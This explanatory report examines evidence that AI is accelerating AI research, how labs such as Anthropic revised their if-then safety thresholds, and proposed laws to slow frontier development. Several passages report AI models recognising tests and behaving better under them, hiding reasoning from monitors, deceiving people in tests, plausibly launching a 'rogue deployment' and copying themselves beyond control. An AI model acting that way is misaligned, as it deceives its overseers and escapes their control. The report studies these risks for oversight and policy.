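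Output is easier to count. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents have more than doubled what each researcher achieves. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

When engineers work faster, AI progress speeds up by less, because engineering is only part of research, experiments also need computing power, and better algorithms are only one source of progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that when engineers worked 1.6 times as fast, AI progress was 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

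Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, runs this reasoning backwards. If AI has doubled overall progress while training compute grows at its old rate, algorithms must be improving perhaps 2.5 times as fast. She assumes that labour and experimental computing matter equally:

rate of discovery ∝ labour^½ × computing^½

With computing unchanged and an assumed exponent of one half on labour, making discoveries 2.5 times as fast takes 2.5², or about 6, times the labour. Cotra raises this to roughly 10 because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, and she notes that this is close to the 12 in the staff polls. The match is weak support because the result depends heavily on the exponent. The 6 would become 4 with an exponent of two thirds and 16 with an exponent of one third.

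### Two companies, two findings

METR tried to measure the pace of progress directly. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures:

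| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's capability index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same index with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The last row matters because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. METR's other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

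METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October, although other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. AI would therefore have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is less than the overall doubling.

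Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR did not try the unreleased models itself. The public evidence makes some acceleration likely, but readers cannot check much of METR's case for a doubling.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up of its own, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, published in the same month (October 2026), even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company attributed an unusually high score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing and organisational investment.

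Yet *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reports an interview, published on 29 November, in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains. The situation may have changed since October, or he may have been counting help that was too small to change the index's trend. The October finding is better evidence because it rests on measurements. It also shows that a company can hand most of its coding to AI without a visible change in its rate of progress.

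Comparing companies would be easier if they published the same numbers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check them. The first measure could rise well before the overall pace of AI development does, so it might provide some warning that an index can't.

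### Behaviour and visible reasoning

Evaluators also watch for behaviour such as cheating, deceiving people or trying to avoid oversight, which is the most direct evidence that harm is likely. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June summarises a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge.

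Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret. METR writes in its earlier progress report that AI systems typically detect when they are being tested and behave better during tests. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous tendency, and a test exposes it 90 per cent of the time. After a clean result, the chance that a model has the tendency falls from 10 to about 1 per cent. If models detect the test and it exposes the tendency only 30 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to about 7 per cent.

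Recognising a test is a precursor of a worrying capability, because a model that can tell when people are watching could behave differently when they are not. It isn't misbehaviour, though, and a harmless model may do it too.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators read it for signs of bad intentions. This works best when a model has to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem, because a complicated plan would then leave traces in the text. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reports that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. The absence of bad intentions in the written reasoning is therefore weaker evidence that a model is safe than it used to be, though an openly stated bad plan is still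 a serious sign. AISI adds that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

### Which signs give the most warning?

Nobody has measured how often these signs are wrong, so the ranking below is a judgement based on the evidence above. The table lists the signs from most warning to least, and its third column ranks them from fewest errors (1) to most (7).

| Sign | Warning it gives | Rank by errors | Most likely error |
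|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training begins | 7 | Misses efficient models |
| Trend in a capability index | A year or more, if the pace holds | 5 | Wrong date when the pace changes |
| Trend in time horizons | Up to about a year | 4 | Overstates ability at real work |
| Component skills | Months | 3 | False alarm, because other steps remain |
| Speed-up of AI research | Little for itself; months for other capabilities | 2 | Wrong size or wrong cause |
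| Uplift trial | Almost none | 1, if large and recent | Misses a modest effect or a newer model |
| Observed behaviour | Almost none | 6 | Misses a model that recognises the test |

The first four signs mainly suggest that a capability is near. Uplift trials and measures of research speed-up can show that it is present. Only observed behaviour is direct evidence of whether a model itself is likely to cause harm.

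A faster pace of research should shorten every estimate of the time remaining. If a trend puts a capability twelve months away at the old pace, doubling the pace puts it six months away. A protective measure that takes nine months to prepare would then be ready three months late instead of three months early.

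## Have AI companies acted when their own thresholds were reached?

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that a model would help a novice make a biological weapon. The burden of those safeguards was manageable. Anthropic had also promised to stop work if it could not protect the world from more dangerous models. In February 2026 it made most of that promise depend on what its competitors do, before its models reached the capability levels at which the promise would have been hardest to keep. It has also redefined several thresholds as its models approached them, sometimes for good reasons.

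### The bargain

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, explained them in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. In his version, a developer also promises to delay a model's release or development if the model reaches the threshold before the protections are ready.

His worked example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The hypothetical attacker has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The model reaches the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then release the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up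 the trained model, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal them. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even keep it.

A company that finds a dangerous capability only after training a model, and lacks the protections it promised, has little choice but to delete the model, so it needs an earlier warning. Nobody can run the definitive experiment, in which novices would build a real weapon. Developers therefore use easier tests that any dangerous model should pass, and are reassured when a model fails them. Karnofsky recommends leaving a buffer by requiring protections when tests suggest the capability is near.

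*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) adds "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could practically run. In one, a model would guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. If the model passes, no practical test could rule out the dangerous capability, and the developer should arguably act as if the model may have it. The paper suggests six thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern hacking, and the others are much cheaper mass persuasion and the automation of AI research. Karnofsky looked for threats with a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion.

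Karnofsky hoped the arrangement would appeal to people who disagreed about when dangerous capabilities would arrive, or whether they ever would. People who thought the danger was close would expect strong protections soon, while sceptics would expect to pay for little more than the tests, because the protections would be needed only if a threshold was reached. He also thought that companies would plan their security work around the thresholds, and that governments could later turn successful promises into law.

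People must still agree on whether the capability has arrived. Karnofsky also did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large profits. He suggested that early promises include an "escape clause" in case a developer that had made none was about to take the lead.

### What the companies promised

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar frameworks by mid-2024. A later edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes the original as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, confirms that Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

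Anthropic named its levels of protection after the biosafety levels used in laboratories. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, was for models that could "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm", with biological weapons as the first concern. It required strong measures against misuse and enough security that "non-state attackers are unlikely to be able to steal model weights". Anthropic left ASL-4 and above, the levels for more dangerous models, largely undefined.

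OpenAI graded risks as low, medium, high or critical. Its first framework, quoted in the Carnegie Endowment primer, allowed the company to release a model only if its "post-mitigation score", meaning its risk after safeguards, was medium or low. OpenAI would also stop developing a model whose risk remained critical after safeguards. Google DeepMind promised less. If a model reached a threshold before protections were ready, the company would "put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols", and the second option allowed it to continue without a pause.

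Anthropic's first policy also included a buffer. Its tests were supposed to give warning while a model still had only a sixth of the "effective compute" at the threshold, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a rate Anthropic has used as an illustration, this buffer gives about ten months' warning, or five if the pace of progress doubles.

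In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that during the first year its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it finished one round of tests three days late. In October 2024 it dropped the fixed buffer, saying that nobody could yet predict capabilities precisely enough to set one. It also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. Both reasons are believable, but dropping the buffer removed the part of the policy that dealt most directly with lead time.

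### The threshold that nobody could rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution. The company had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer show that the model was safely below it. The main new protection was a set of classifiers, AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. OpenAI took a similar step that July with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks. The company treated the system as having high capability in biology, though it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

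These are the best examples of if-then commitments working. Each company had described the danger in advance and accepted some cost and inconvenience in response to an uncertain result, as Karnofsky's buffer requires. Anthropic (2026) says its policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, and that some other companies adopted similar ones.

However, on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that was about to apply. The standard already didn't require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version also excluded other sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the danger came from many people getting unguarded access, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the safeguards than through theft by one of a few employees. That is a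 fair argument about amateur bioweapons, but the timing of the change invites suspicion.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports the other, worse failure, in which the classifiers did not run on some contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people took part in those conversations, which the system had marked as internal use. When Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026, it raised its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low". The company had recognised the threshold and announced the right protection, but it did not notice for eleven months that part of that protection was missing.

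### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3 on 24 February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic said it had hoped to use each threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act, but found capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing was not good evidence that the risk was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. This uncertainty about its own models left Anthropic poorly placed to convince its rivals.

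Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and some of the protections it had imagined for later levels looked impossible for one company to provide alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

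Version 3, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), therefore separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It publishes its own safety goals and promises to grade its progress, but the goals are "not hard commitments". In return, the policy requires Anthropic to provide more information by publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outsiders must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out important evidence.

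Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, but Anthropic has not yet matched their safeguards. Neither condition holds in a close race with even one careless rival, the situation that people worried about racing fear most, so the policy requires no delay there. A revision in April made it clearer that Anthropic may also pause in other cases, which any company can do without a policy.

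### When the tests run out

The threshold for automating AI research has been even harder to judge than the one for biology. Until February 2026, the threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but conceded that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Models had already done too well on most of Anthropic's automated tests for those tests to show that a model was below the threshold.

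Anthropic's first risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why this was weak evidence. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could, with modest improvements to the tools around it, replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as below 50 per cent, so someone who thought the chance was 40 per cent would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. Staff also read in the survey's opening lines that it was a main input in deciding whether the threshold had been reached.

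Five people initially gave a higher answer. After contacting them, Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but noted that following up only with people who gave worrying answers could bias the result towards reassurance. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research without fully automating it.

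METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any important field. Evidence from public use helps in assessing a model already on sale, but a company deciding whether to release one doesn't have it yet. The review was also limited because Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though Anthropic removed nothing.

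By August the judgement was harder still. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic kept the risk from automated research at "low" with noticeably less conviction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes a newer test called CoBench, made of technical problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. It measures how often a model can find the root cause, and leaves out problems that Claude Mythos Preview solves reliably. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85 per cent would indicate a model able to replace its research staff:

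| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| "Model 2", unreleased | 62.8% |
| Level Anthropic associates with replacing its researchers | about 85% |

A test on which scores can still rise is better than a survey with a "below 50 per cent" option. But the 85 per cent figure is a guess, and diagnosing a known problem is only part of research. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 but was not slowing development broadly.

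### Do thresholds move as models approach them?

Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a company's threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects companies to act if a model is obviously dangerous but below the threshold. He credits Anthropic with good decisions so far, but points out that promises made in advance were supposed to replace case-by-case judgement.

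Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how much a definition can change:

| Version of the policy | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Fully automating entry-level research; at a higher level, dramatically speeding up progress |
| February 2026 | Being able to fit two years of 2018–24 progress into one |
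| April 2026 | The same, with a note that this means progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Replacing all research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or doubling the pace of progress, plausibly through automation |

Anthropic dropped the entry-level test two weeks after saying it was becoming hard to rule out that the threshold had been reached. This looks like the clearest case of a company moving its own threshold, though the practical effect was small. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it was controlling the risk of models pursuing goals of their own, and it had already begun publishing reports on that risk. Version 3 made such reports routine.

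The July revision, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), matters more. It counts the threshold as crossed only if AI could replace the company's whole research staff or if overall progress speeds up dramatically. Suppose progress from other sources falls enough to halve the overall pace, but AI doubles it back to the original level. This would not trigger the threshold, even though half of all progress would now depend on AI. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, which a steady pace would not indicate. The rule is reasonable for that purpose, but the company would rely on AI systems it might not fully understand just as heavily as if its overall pace had doubled.

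Even under this definition, it may be unclear whether the threshold was reached. METR's estimate for October, a doubling due mostly to AI, is almost exactly at the threshold, and the true figure could be well above or below it.

In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, making it harder to reach in one respect and easier in another. The earlier version covered models that could "significantly help" a capable team, while the new one requires a model that can replace scarce, world-leading specialists. Mowshowitz worries that this leaves out other ways a model might help. But the new version also covers weapons about as damaging as Covid, whereas the earlier one concerned only far more damaging weapons.

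Some critics argue that AI companies should already have paused until safety researchers agreed on what protections were needed. They reason that a careful developer writing if-then commitments in 2020 might well have promised to pause if a model deceived people or pretended to share its developers' aims, and models have since done such things in tests. Some of the results are disputed, but these critics say a developer should pause when a system looks potentially dangerous, without waiting for certainty.

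The experiment is somewhat unfair, because anyone writing the 2020 promises today knows what models have since done and can choose conditions they have already met. Real promises from that period could also have set thresholds too low. Anthropic's 2023 policy would have required ASL-3 protections for a model able to copy itself and survive on its own, but the company later decided that the level of ability it had specified did not justify them. In October 2024 it turned that threshold into a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing. But the critics are right that people get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them, and a company that revises its thresholds with each generation of models may never notice how far its standards have moved.

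The companies can reply that they always said the early thresholds were provisional. Karnofsky described them in 2024 as "educated guesses" that developers would refine, and warned that many tests and protections might look ill-conceived within a year or two. Companies would also be tempted to promise very little if they could never relax a rule. These are good reasons to allow revision in general, but they don't show that a particular revision was justified. Mowshowitz accepts that a company may loosen a threshold on good evidence, but asks for a much higher standard of proof when a model is about to cross it. Under version 3 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes. The board approves them after consulting a trust that helps to oversee the company, and doesn't need agreement from anyone independent of that structure.

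### Does it help if one company stops?

Anthropic's main argument for weakening its promise is that if one careful company paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company could also no longer do safety research on the best models. If the nearest rival is three months behind and works independently, pausing delays the next dangerous capability by only about three months.

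But rivals don't work independently of Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that other developers train models on Claude's answers, use Claude in their own research and pick up Anthropic's ideas, and that its success draws investment into the field. If Anthropic stopped, its rivals would probably slow down too, by an amount nobody has measured. The argument also applies only to pauses, because guarding a model's weights and blocking dangerous requests reduce the risk from that model whatever competitors do. Anthropic still promises to maintain at least ASL-3 protections, although it failed to apply some of them to contractors' conversations for eleven months.

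The problem was known before 2026. Karnofsky had proposed escape clauses for it in 2024, and Anthropic had expected from the start that it would need governments' help at higher levels. It assumed that the danger would be clear enough by then for governments to help. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, which Anthropic counts as a success for its approach. These rules largely let companies choose their own thresholds.

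## What evidence would justify which AI intervention?

Weak evidence of a dangerous AI capability can justify requiring companies to report on their work, letting outsiders inspect it, and preparing to slow it down. A pause or ban is far more disruptive, so it needs stronger evidence, unless little time remains or the harm would be irreversible. The laws in force in late 2026 mostly require companies to report and to manage risks by their own standards. American proposals from the same year range from a two-week wait to prison for anyone who develops certain systems, and one would probably outlaw models people already use.

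### Laws in force

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish information about such a model when they release it and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. These duties apply even without evidence that a model is dangerous, and the law does not require a company to stop if its model is found to be dangerous.

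It takes little evidence to justify such a light burden, but the trigger is already out of date because, according to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 fall below it.

The European Union set its threshold ten times lower. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", and companies can show that they meet the resulting duties by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). Signatories define tiers of risk and estimate when a future model will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. They may continue developing or selling a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The code therefore makes the if-then commitment close to a legal duty, but each company sets the conditions that trigger its own commitment.

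### Proposals to slow AI research

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that had 1,324 signatures when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it. The letter warns that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing that research, but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

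Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants a law that slows it. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or testers they license would examine the models, and outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public were unacceptable.

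Amodei's most specific proposal would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it is dissatisfied with its progress on safety. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

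How much time would these measures buy? Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence:

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
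|---|---|---|
| AI matches the best human AI researchers | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90 days' wait) |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60–90 days' wait) |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) |

The delays add up over several generations of models, but they stay modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay sets back dangerous capabilities by just two or three days, for a similar reason. These figures all depend on one model of AI progress, so their agreement is weak confirmation. They still make it doubtful that the waits would provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in an earlier essay. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the plan to slowing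 from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

Waiting also gives people time to examine a model before it helps build the next one. METR needed 77 days to assess the pace of research at Anthropic. Checking a single model might take less time, but two weeks looks too short for anything similar, and 60 to 90 days is about right.

The AI Futures Project had proposed stronger measures in August. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options:

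1. A temporary pause on improving the most capable models.
2. Minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 per cent for serving outside users and 25 per cent for safety research whose code and results the company publishes. That would leave 5 per cent for everything else.
3. A rule that companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine.
4. A limit on risk, such as less than a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe a month, with independent assessors making the estimates.

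They consider the last option the best in principle and the hardest to carry out. Their example is less strict than it sounds, because a risk of 1 per cent a month adds up to about 11 per cent a year.

Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to ban models that improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity, according to a summary Khanna gave CNBC in September, cited in Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026). The agency would also license the training and deployment of models.

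The most restrictive bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Penalties would reach 20 years in prison in some cases (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The Office of Senator Sanders argues that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all promised to stop or delay work if safeguards fell behind, and did nothing meaningful to keep their word. This criticism is too harsh on the companies' 2025 safeguards, but none of those promises had led to a pause when the sponsors introduced the bill.

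The bill also bans any system with a "precursor" trait, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first trait as "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and points out that the sponsors' press release credits existing models with automating research. By the sponsors' description, then, existing models already have the trait. People who want to stop immediately may not mind, but nobody can use such a trait to detect when the danger has become greater than it is today.

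Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal suggested collecting evidence first. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part and hand over code and model weights on request, according to LegisTrack, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* notes that Congress would receive a detailed recommendation for permanent oversight within 360 days.

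| Law or proposal | Trigger | Proof required | Action | Condition for lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations | None of danger | Publish plans, report incidents | None |
| EU code | Model presumed to pose systemic risk | Company's own risk assessment | Add safeguards or hold the model back | Company judges the risk acceptable |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Developing an advanced AI system | None of danger | Government testing | Seven years pass without renewal |
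| Staff letter | None | None | Build tools for slowing research | Does not apply |
| Anthropic's wait | Each model that advances the frontier | Company's own judgement | No use in research to improve capabilities | 14 days pass |
| Amodei's proposed wait | A significantly more capable frontier model | Evidence of capability | No use in improving later models | 60–90 days pass, unless an agency extends them |
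| AI Futures, age rule | Using a model for AI research | Date its training ended | Only older models allowed | The model is old enough, perhaps nine months |
| AI Futures, risk limit | Risk above a set level | Independent assessments | Company must reduce the risk | Risk falls below the level |
| Khanna's bill | A model that improves itself or alters its own controls | Evidence that it does so | Ban | Safeguards exist and an agency approves |
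| Sanders–Casar pause | Advanced AI development | None beyond that | Pause | New department issues rules |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Superintelligence or a precursor trait | Evidence of capability | Ban | None for superintelligence |

### Matching the evidence to the action

Under the simple decision model described earlier, a measure that costs a tenth as much is worth adopting at roughly a tenth of the probability of danger. Reporting rules cost little, and the information they produce is useful even if the danger turns out not to be real. So a rising time horizon or a survey of engineers can be a good reason to make a company publish its measurements, even though either would be a poor reason to halt its research.

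Preparing for an intervention should require equally little evidence. A government cannot use a waiting period that nobody has written into law, or check that a pause is being followed without inspectors who know where to look. This is the best argument for the staff letter, and building the tools commits nobody to using them. Amodei's plan to let an agency extend the waiting period would also establish the legal authority before anyone needs it.

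Several weak signs can add up to strong evidence. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will fully automate AI research within a year, and that a certain sign appears 90 per cent of the time if this is going to happen and 30 per cent of the time if it isn't. Seeing the sign raises the chance from 10 to 25 per cent. A second sign of the same quality raises it to 50, and a third to 75. But this calculation holds only if the signs are independent. Time horizons and capability indices both depend heavily on tasks that a computer can check, so a rise in both is weaker evidence than two independent signs would be.

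A pause stops useful work along with dangerous work, so it should normally wait for evidence that the capability is present and that existing safeguards would probably fail. Acting on less evidence can be justified when the protection takes so long to arrange that waiting for another sign would use up the time left. It can also be justified when the harm would be irreversible. A government can lift an unnecessary pause, although it can't recover the lost time, but nobody can recall a model that has copied itself out of its developers' control. Even when the harm would be irreversible, there should also be evidence of a plausible route from the capability to the harm, as with the precautionary principle.

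People who accept all this can still disagree about what to do now. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to build superintelligent AI safely, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible while seeking a deal with China. Amodei thinks careful work at a slower pace can achieve safety. The dispute resembles Mosca's inequality, with the time needed to make AI safe in place of the time needed to replace encryption. If making AI safe takes ten years and superintelligence is three years away, safety work started today would finish too late, and today's signs justify a pause. The case for a pause depends on both timelines, but researchers have measured the pace of AI capabilities far more carefully than they have estimated how long safety will take.

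### Four objections

President Trump has described AI as a race with China, and many opponents of restrictions reason that rivals abroad will continue regardless. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which train on the outputs of American models and would have less advanced models to steal. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei argues that America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that the country has other ways to hold China back.

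These replies work for short delays, because reporting gives up almost none of the American lead over China and a 60-day wait gives up a few months of it. Lifland accepts that they don't work for a pause of many years, which would last far longer than the lead. A long pause therefore needs either an agreement or evidence that continuing is more dangerous than falling behind.

Companies can also game a trigger. Anthropic's waiting period begins after it trains a model that "advances the frontier", so a company under such a rule might improve a model in steps too small to count, or delay declaring that training has finished. In estimating the benefit, Lifland generously assumes that the rule covers every small improvement. Models can distort the evidence too, by behaving better when they detect a test.

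Evaluators inside the company make it harder to disguise other work as safety research because they can see how people use a model. Lifland and colleagues also suggest keeping some benchmarks private and requiring companies to publish the results of safety research, which discourages such disguises. A rule based on a model's age leaves less room for dispute than a limit on risk. It would also delay some harmless research, which is reasonable at the middle stages of the danger but hard to justify at the start.

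Temporary powers tend to persist, and several of these proposals would make that easy. The Sanders–Casar pause ends only when a department that doesn't exist yet has written its rules, and Khanna's ban ends only when an agency approves. Neither has a deadline. The 2025 suspension of gain-of-function projects has far outlasted its planned end for much the same reason. An expiry date like the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would help, but it can also remove a protection while the danger remains. It might be better for a pause to lapse after six months unless the agency publishes new evidence for renewing it.

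Some dangers may give no sign. A model might hide what it can do, or a research group might combine known parts and get a sudden jump in ability. No threshold helps with a danger that nobody can detect. Amodei's three-month wait has an advantage over an if-then commitment here, because it applies to every significantly more capable model, including those that pass all their tests. The delay gives evaluators time to find problems and developers time to tighten security, even if nobody knows what to look for. Society's general defences against hackers and epidemics are also useful without anyone detecting the danger first. But if inspection during the wait doesn't reveal a well-hidden danger, the wait only postpones it.

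### A worked example: AI that speeds up AI research

Faster AI research is a good test of this approach because people have measured it, and because Amodei regards its extreme form as too dangerous for any company to attempt. He describes that form as models that build their own successors, which build theirs, without human intervention or understanding. AI cannot do this yet, but he thinks it may be able to soon. The stages below are one way of applying the argument:

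| Stage | What people would observe | What it would warrant |
|---|---|---|
| Early | AI writes most code and staff feel much faster, but overall progress keeps its old pace | Shared public measurements, outside evaluators in each company, a law allowing a wait |
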